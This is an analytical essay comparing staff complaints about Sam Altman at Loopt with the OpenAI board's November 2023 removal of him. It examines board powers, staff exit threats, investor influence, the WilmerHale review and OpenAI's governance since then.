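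Loopt is most useful for judging explanations of the November 2023 removal that apply only to OpenAI. Some of Altman's supporters blamed directors who were frightened of AI, and others saw a power struggle among executives. Neither AI safety nor Sutskever's rivalry with Pachocki was an issue at Loopt, yet managers there also reportedly told their board that Altman said things that weren't true. This makes it somewhat less likely that the trouble at OpenAI was only about AI or office politics. Loopt is little help in deciding whether Altman told Murati the truth about the safety review, because the lawyer's denial and the Slack messages are much better evidence of that.

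## What the two cases show about boards

The directors of Loopt and OpenAI heard similar complaints about Altman and made opposite decisions, but he ended up in charge both times.

| | Loopt | OpenAI, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who complained | Senior staff, about a dozen of them by Hagey's count | Sutskever, who was also a director, and Murati |
| Whom the directors answered to | Shareholders, above all the venture firms | Nobody outside the board; their duty was to the nonprofit's mission |
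| What the board decided | To keep Altman | To dismiss him |
| Who threatened to leave | Executives, unless Altman went | Nearly all the employees, unless Altman returned |
| What happened | Altman ran the company until its sale | Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left |

### What the directors could check

Unlike anyone known to have complained at Loopt, Sutskever had a vote on the board. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which summarises Hagey's account, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman, so they would not have had a majority without Sutskever. Loopt's managers had to persuade a board that included one of Altman's main investors.

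Toner testified that a starting point for the removal was Sutskever confiding his concerns (Click2Houston, 2026). Sutskever and Murati then sent evidence to the sympathetic directors in self-deleting emails. The directors also knew some things without needing Sutskever to confirm them. Toner said in a podcast that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), although failing to tell the board about a launch is different from lying to it.

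The directors had also compared notes and concluded that Altman was misreporting their views on Toner. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, according to the technology site The Decoder. By the end, directors felt they had to double-check nearly everything he told them, according to a November 2023 Journal article that Nieman Lab (2023) excerpted. Altman's defenders said they knew of no episodes that would justify such distrust.

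Toner said OpenAI's board took so long to act because Altman had a harmless-sounding explanation for every incident. Loopt's directors may have had the same difficulty with the "paper cuts". A director who sees the chief executive every month or two can excuse each small untruth, while a manager who works with him every day sees them add up. Staff complaints can therefore deserve attention even when the examples sound petty. It isn't known which examples Loopt's directors heard, or whether they asked for any.

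OpenAI's directors kept their discussions secret, presumably because they expected Altman to organise resistance. That meant they couldn't put the allegations to him or prepare the staff for his departure. Even Emmett Shear, their choice for interim chief executive, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

### Two exit threats

A board should give in to employees' threat to quit if the chance that they will leave, multiplied by the damage their leaving would do, is greater than the harm from doing what they ask.

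Some invented figures show how much the likelihood of departures needed to justify giving in can vary. Suppose that losing Altman would have cost Loopt a fifth of its value, and losing the executives a third. The board should have given in only if it thought the executives were more than 60% likely to leave. Now suppose that taking Altman back would have cost OpenAI a fifth of its value, but that losing almost everyone else would have destroyed the company. Its board should have given in even if it thought the chance of that loss was just over 20%. The real chance was probably much higher, since staff could follow Altman to Microsoft.

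OpenAI's directors didn't have to measure value in money, and could in principle have let the company fail if they thought that best for the mission. But if its researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same work for a company that answers to its shareholders, and the directors would have kept their seats with little left to oversee.

The letter from OpenAI's staff is weaker evidence of their trust in Altman than the number of signatures suggests. Many signatories owned shares that they hoped to sell soon, and the company's collapse would have made those shares worthless. Sutskever signed even though he had spent weeks making the case against Altman. Loopt's executives, by contrast, risked their jobs to get rid of a chief executive. Taking that risk is some evidence that they meant what they said, but it didn't make them harder to replace.

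### Investors' support or Altman's value

Investors' support may have decided both cases, whatever the boards' formal powers. The Loopt case is a poor test of this idea because a Sequoia partner sat on the board. Altman would have kept his job whether Sequoia swayed the other directors or all the directors weighed the complaints and sided with him.

OpenAI is a better test, since Microsoft had a large investment but no vote. Investors didn't prevent the dismissal, and when they pressed the board over the weekend to reverse it, the board appointed Shear anyway. The directors gave way only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Microsoft's money mattered a great deal, mostly because it gave the staff somewhere to go.

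Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI* that Altman believes the company would have fallen apart without two friends, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway. Neither had a vote at OpenAI. They talked Altman out of starting a rival company, and Chesky, who was also a friend of Shear's, helped broker the talks that brought Altman back. Altman had mentored Chesky at Y Combinator in 2009, while still running Loopt. Altman's departure from Y Combinator also fits the idea that his backers matter more than his title, because the people who asked him to leave were his backers there.

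OpenAI's investors evidently thought formal powers mattered. *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a collection of criticisms compiled by the watchdog groups the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, notes that OpenAI admitted changing its structure because investors had made their funding conditional on it. The investors wanted the limit on their returns removed, so their demand wasn't only about who could fire Altman. Still, they would have had less reason to insist on new rules if they could always get their way informally.

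Both outcomes may instead reflect a reasonable judgement of Altman's value to each company. Loopt depended on deals with phone carriers and on investors' patience, and the directors may have thought that nobody else available could manage both. The sale in 2012 doesn't show whether they were right, because nobody knows how Loopt would have done under someone else.

At OpenAI, the case for Altman's value looks much stronger in hindsight. By April 2026 the company was planning to go public at a valuation of around $850 billion. But the directors who dismissed him were supposed to protect a mission, and a high valuation doesn't show whether they could believe what he told them. They also took him back under threat of losing the company, so his return is better evidence of how badly they needed the staff than of their opinion of him.

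The two readings overlap, because investors usually support a founder they think is valuable. Investors' support probably decided the outcome at Loopt, while the staff decided it at OpenAI. Loopt's directors evidently thought the company could survive without the people complaining.

Hagey regards nonprofit control of an investor-funded company as inherently unstable, and the November 2023 removal is good evidence for that view. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the company depended on other people for money, computers and labour. At Loopt, the investors who supplied the money also had the votes on the board. That made the board more stable, but it left dissatisfied staff with no one else to appeal to.

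Altman has called the removal "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", according to Rogelberg, and said he wished he had done things differently. Critics and supporters can both accept that description, because the failure could be the decision to dismiss him, the way the board did it, or the board's inability to uphold the decision.

### The WilmerHale review and the dispute over it

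Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined OpenAI's board when Altman returned, and they oversaw the WilmerHale review, which concentrated on the events surrounding his dismissal. The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024 but published only a summary (OODA Loop, 2024).

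According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale attributed Altman's removal to a loss of trust between him and the previous board, and ruled out concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because boards can dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct, and very little that a chief executive does will ever require dismissal. The same two findings would fit most dismissals.

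The summary contains no finding on whether Altman misled the directors, the original accusation. WilmerHale did find that the board had acted hastily, without warning the important people affected, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor also said the review found that the old board had acted in good faith.

Altman then rejoined the board alongside three new directors. OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines, as The Star's *Sam Altman will return to OpenAI's board with three new directors* (2024) reported, and set up a whistleblower hotline. The hotline lets staff complain without first finding a sympathetic director, which the Loopt executives and Sutskever had to do.

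In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that they stood by the dismissal, and concluded more broadly that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) quotes them as saying that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact. They agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation.

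The reply only partly answers the criticism. Taylor and Summers stressed that the dismissal hadn't arisen from worries about the pace of AI development, but Toner has mostly attributed it to concerns about Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Their experience of Altman is relevant, though he had strong reason to be forthcoming while a law firm was investigating him. He had also made a new board a condition of his return and wanted one that "would work with me", as he later testified, according to The Mendocino Voice. On the other hand, Taylor and Summers knew WilmerHale's findings in far more detail than the public does, and Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to the loss of their board seats.

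### Complaints from an earlier job

No available source settles whether OpenAI's directors knew of the Loopt appeals before November 2023. Toner traces the decision to Sutskever's approach and to Altman's behaviour at OpenAI. She mentioned Loopt in the 2024 podcast, but by then the Journal's article had been out for five months. The directors could easily have been unaware of the appeals. The Journal reported that for years even some of Altman's closest associates, including the investor Peter Thiel, didn't know how he came to leave Y Combinator, a far more prominent job. But board members may also have heard rumours that they never discussed publicly.

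If OpenAI's directors had known about the Loopt appeals, it should probably have made them more careful rather than quicker to dismiss Altman. The best time to use an old complaint is before appointing someone. A board can ask former subordinates as well as former investors for references, and can ask earlier directors whether staff ever tried to have the candidate removed. Altman's investors would have given him glowing references, but Mark Jacobstein, Loopt's former chief operating officer, might have given a more useful one.

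An old complaint about a sitting chief executive is a reason for directors to check the executive's current statements independently. For example, they can ask the company's lawyer directly whether a safety review is necessary, and can meet senior staff without the chief executive present. They can also keep a record of small discrepancies so that they can judge them together. If a pattern emerges, they should put the examples to the chief executive before deciding, which neither board is known to have done.

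A director who has heard that a chief executive lies may treat an honest mistake as a lie, and someone who behaved badly at 24 could then never recover from it. But OpenAI's directors ended up double-checking nearly everything without, as far as anyone knows, being influenced by what happened at Loopt. Knowing that history might have made them less willing to accept innocent explanations in the early years, when they could still have raised the problem with Altman calmly.

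Loopt has come up since then mostly in arguments among outsiders. Creators AI and Aqel (2025) write in *Can OpenAI Still Be Trusted?* that *The OpenAI Files* includes the attempt to remove Altman at Loopt. The complaints they describe, about personal projects and trivial lies, closely match the Journal's account, so this is probably the same evidence. Nolan (2025) points out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the compilation had already appeared in the press. The compilation's recommendation that companies carefully vet AI leaders for integrity is sensible whether or not the Loopt staff were right.

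In a legal filing, Altman's lawyers called his cross-examination at the Musk trial, which included the Loopt appeals, "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. The description is fair for the Loopt material, which the jury heard in a lawyer's questions rather than in testimony from anyone who had gone to Loopt's board, but less fair for the accounts of former OpenAI executives and directors, who testified under oath.

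### OpenAI's board since the removal

OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan in May 2025. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees the business.

OpenAI's nonprofit owns only part of the business, although OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes it as the owner. Altman testified that its stake was worth about $200 billion, which would be roughly a quarter of a company worth $850 billion. The other shareholders could together outvote it, so its power over the chief executive depends on special rights to choose the company's directors. Musk argued in his unsuccessful suit that the nonprofit had been pushed aside, and he wanted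 the court to undo the conversion.

Altman is chief executive of both the foundation and the company. Musk's lawyer asked whether Altman could fire himself if he misbehaved, and Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so." The question was a little unfair, because dismissing him is the directors' job. But directors who rely on Altman for information about the company now also depend on him to run the nonprofit that is supposed to supervise it, so they need other sources of information even more than the old board did.

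In April 2026 the Journal reported that a few shareholders were privately questioning whether Altman should lead OpenAI as a public company, and had suggested Taylor as a successor. Business Today (2026), summarising the report, quotes Taylor as calling Altman "uniquely qualified" for the job. The company's leaders and largest investors also supported him.

The doubts were largely about Altman's outside interests. According to The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company*, he reportedly wanted OpenAI to lead a new investment in Helion, a nuclear-fusion company in which he has a large stake, and to back Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which he also owns shares. Altman testified in May that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. The board has strengthened its policy on such conflicts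 but, according to the Journal, has never published the details.

This somewhat resembles the complaint at Loopt that Altman moved engineers onto a dating app, since both concern a chief executive using company resources for something else he cares about. But nobody has reported that he had a personal stake in the app, and an executive with a financial interest in both sides of a deal is a more serious problem for a board than one who is easily distracted.

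Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO* that Altman put his excitement about running a public company at "0%", though OpenAI was still taking steps towards a share sale in June. A listing would oblige OpenAI to publish its accounts and disclose major dealings with its executives' other companies, so directors and shareholders would depend less on what Altman chose to tell them. But it wouldn't by itself let shareholders remove him, because even the largest investors would still have to persuade the directors the foundation had chosen.
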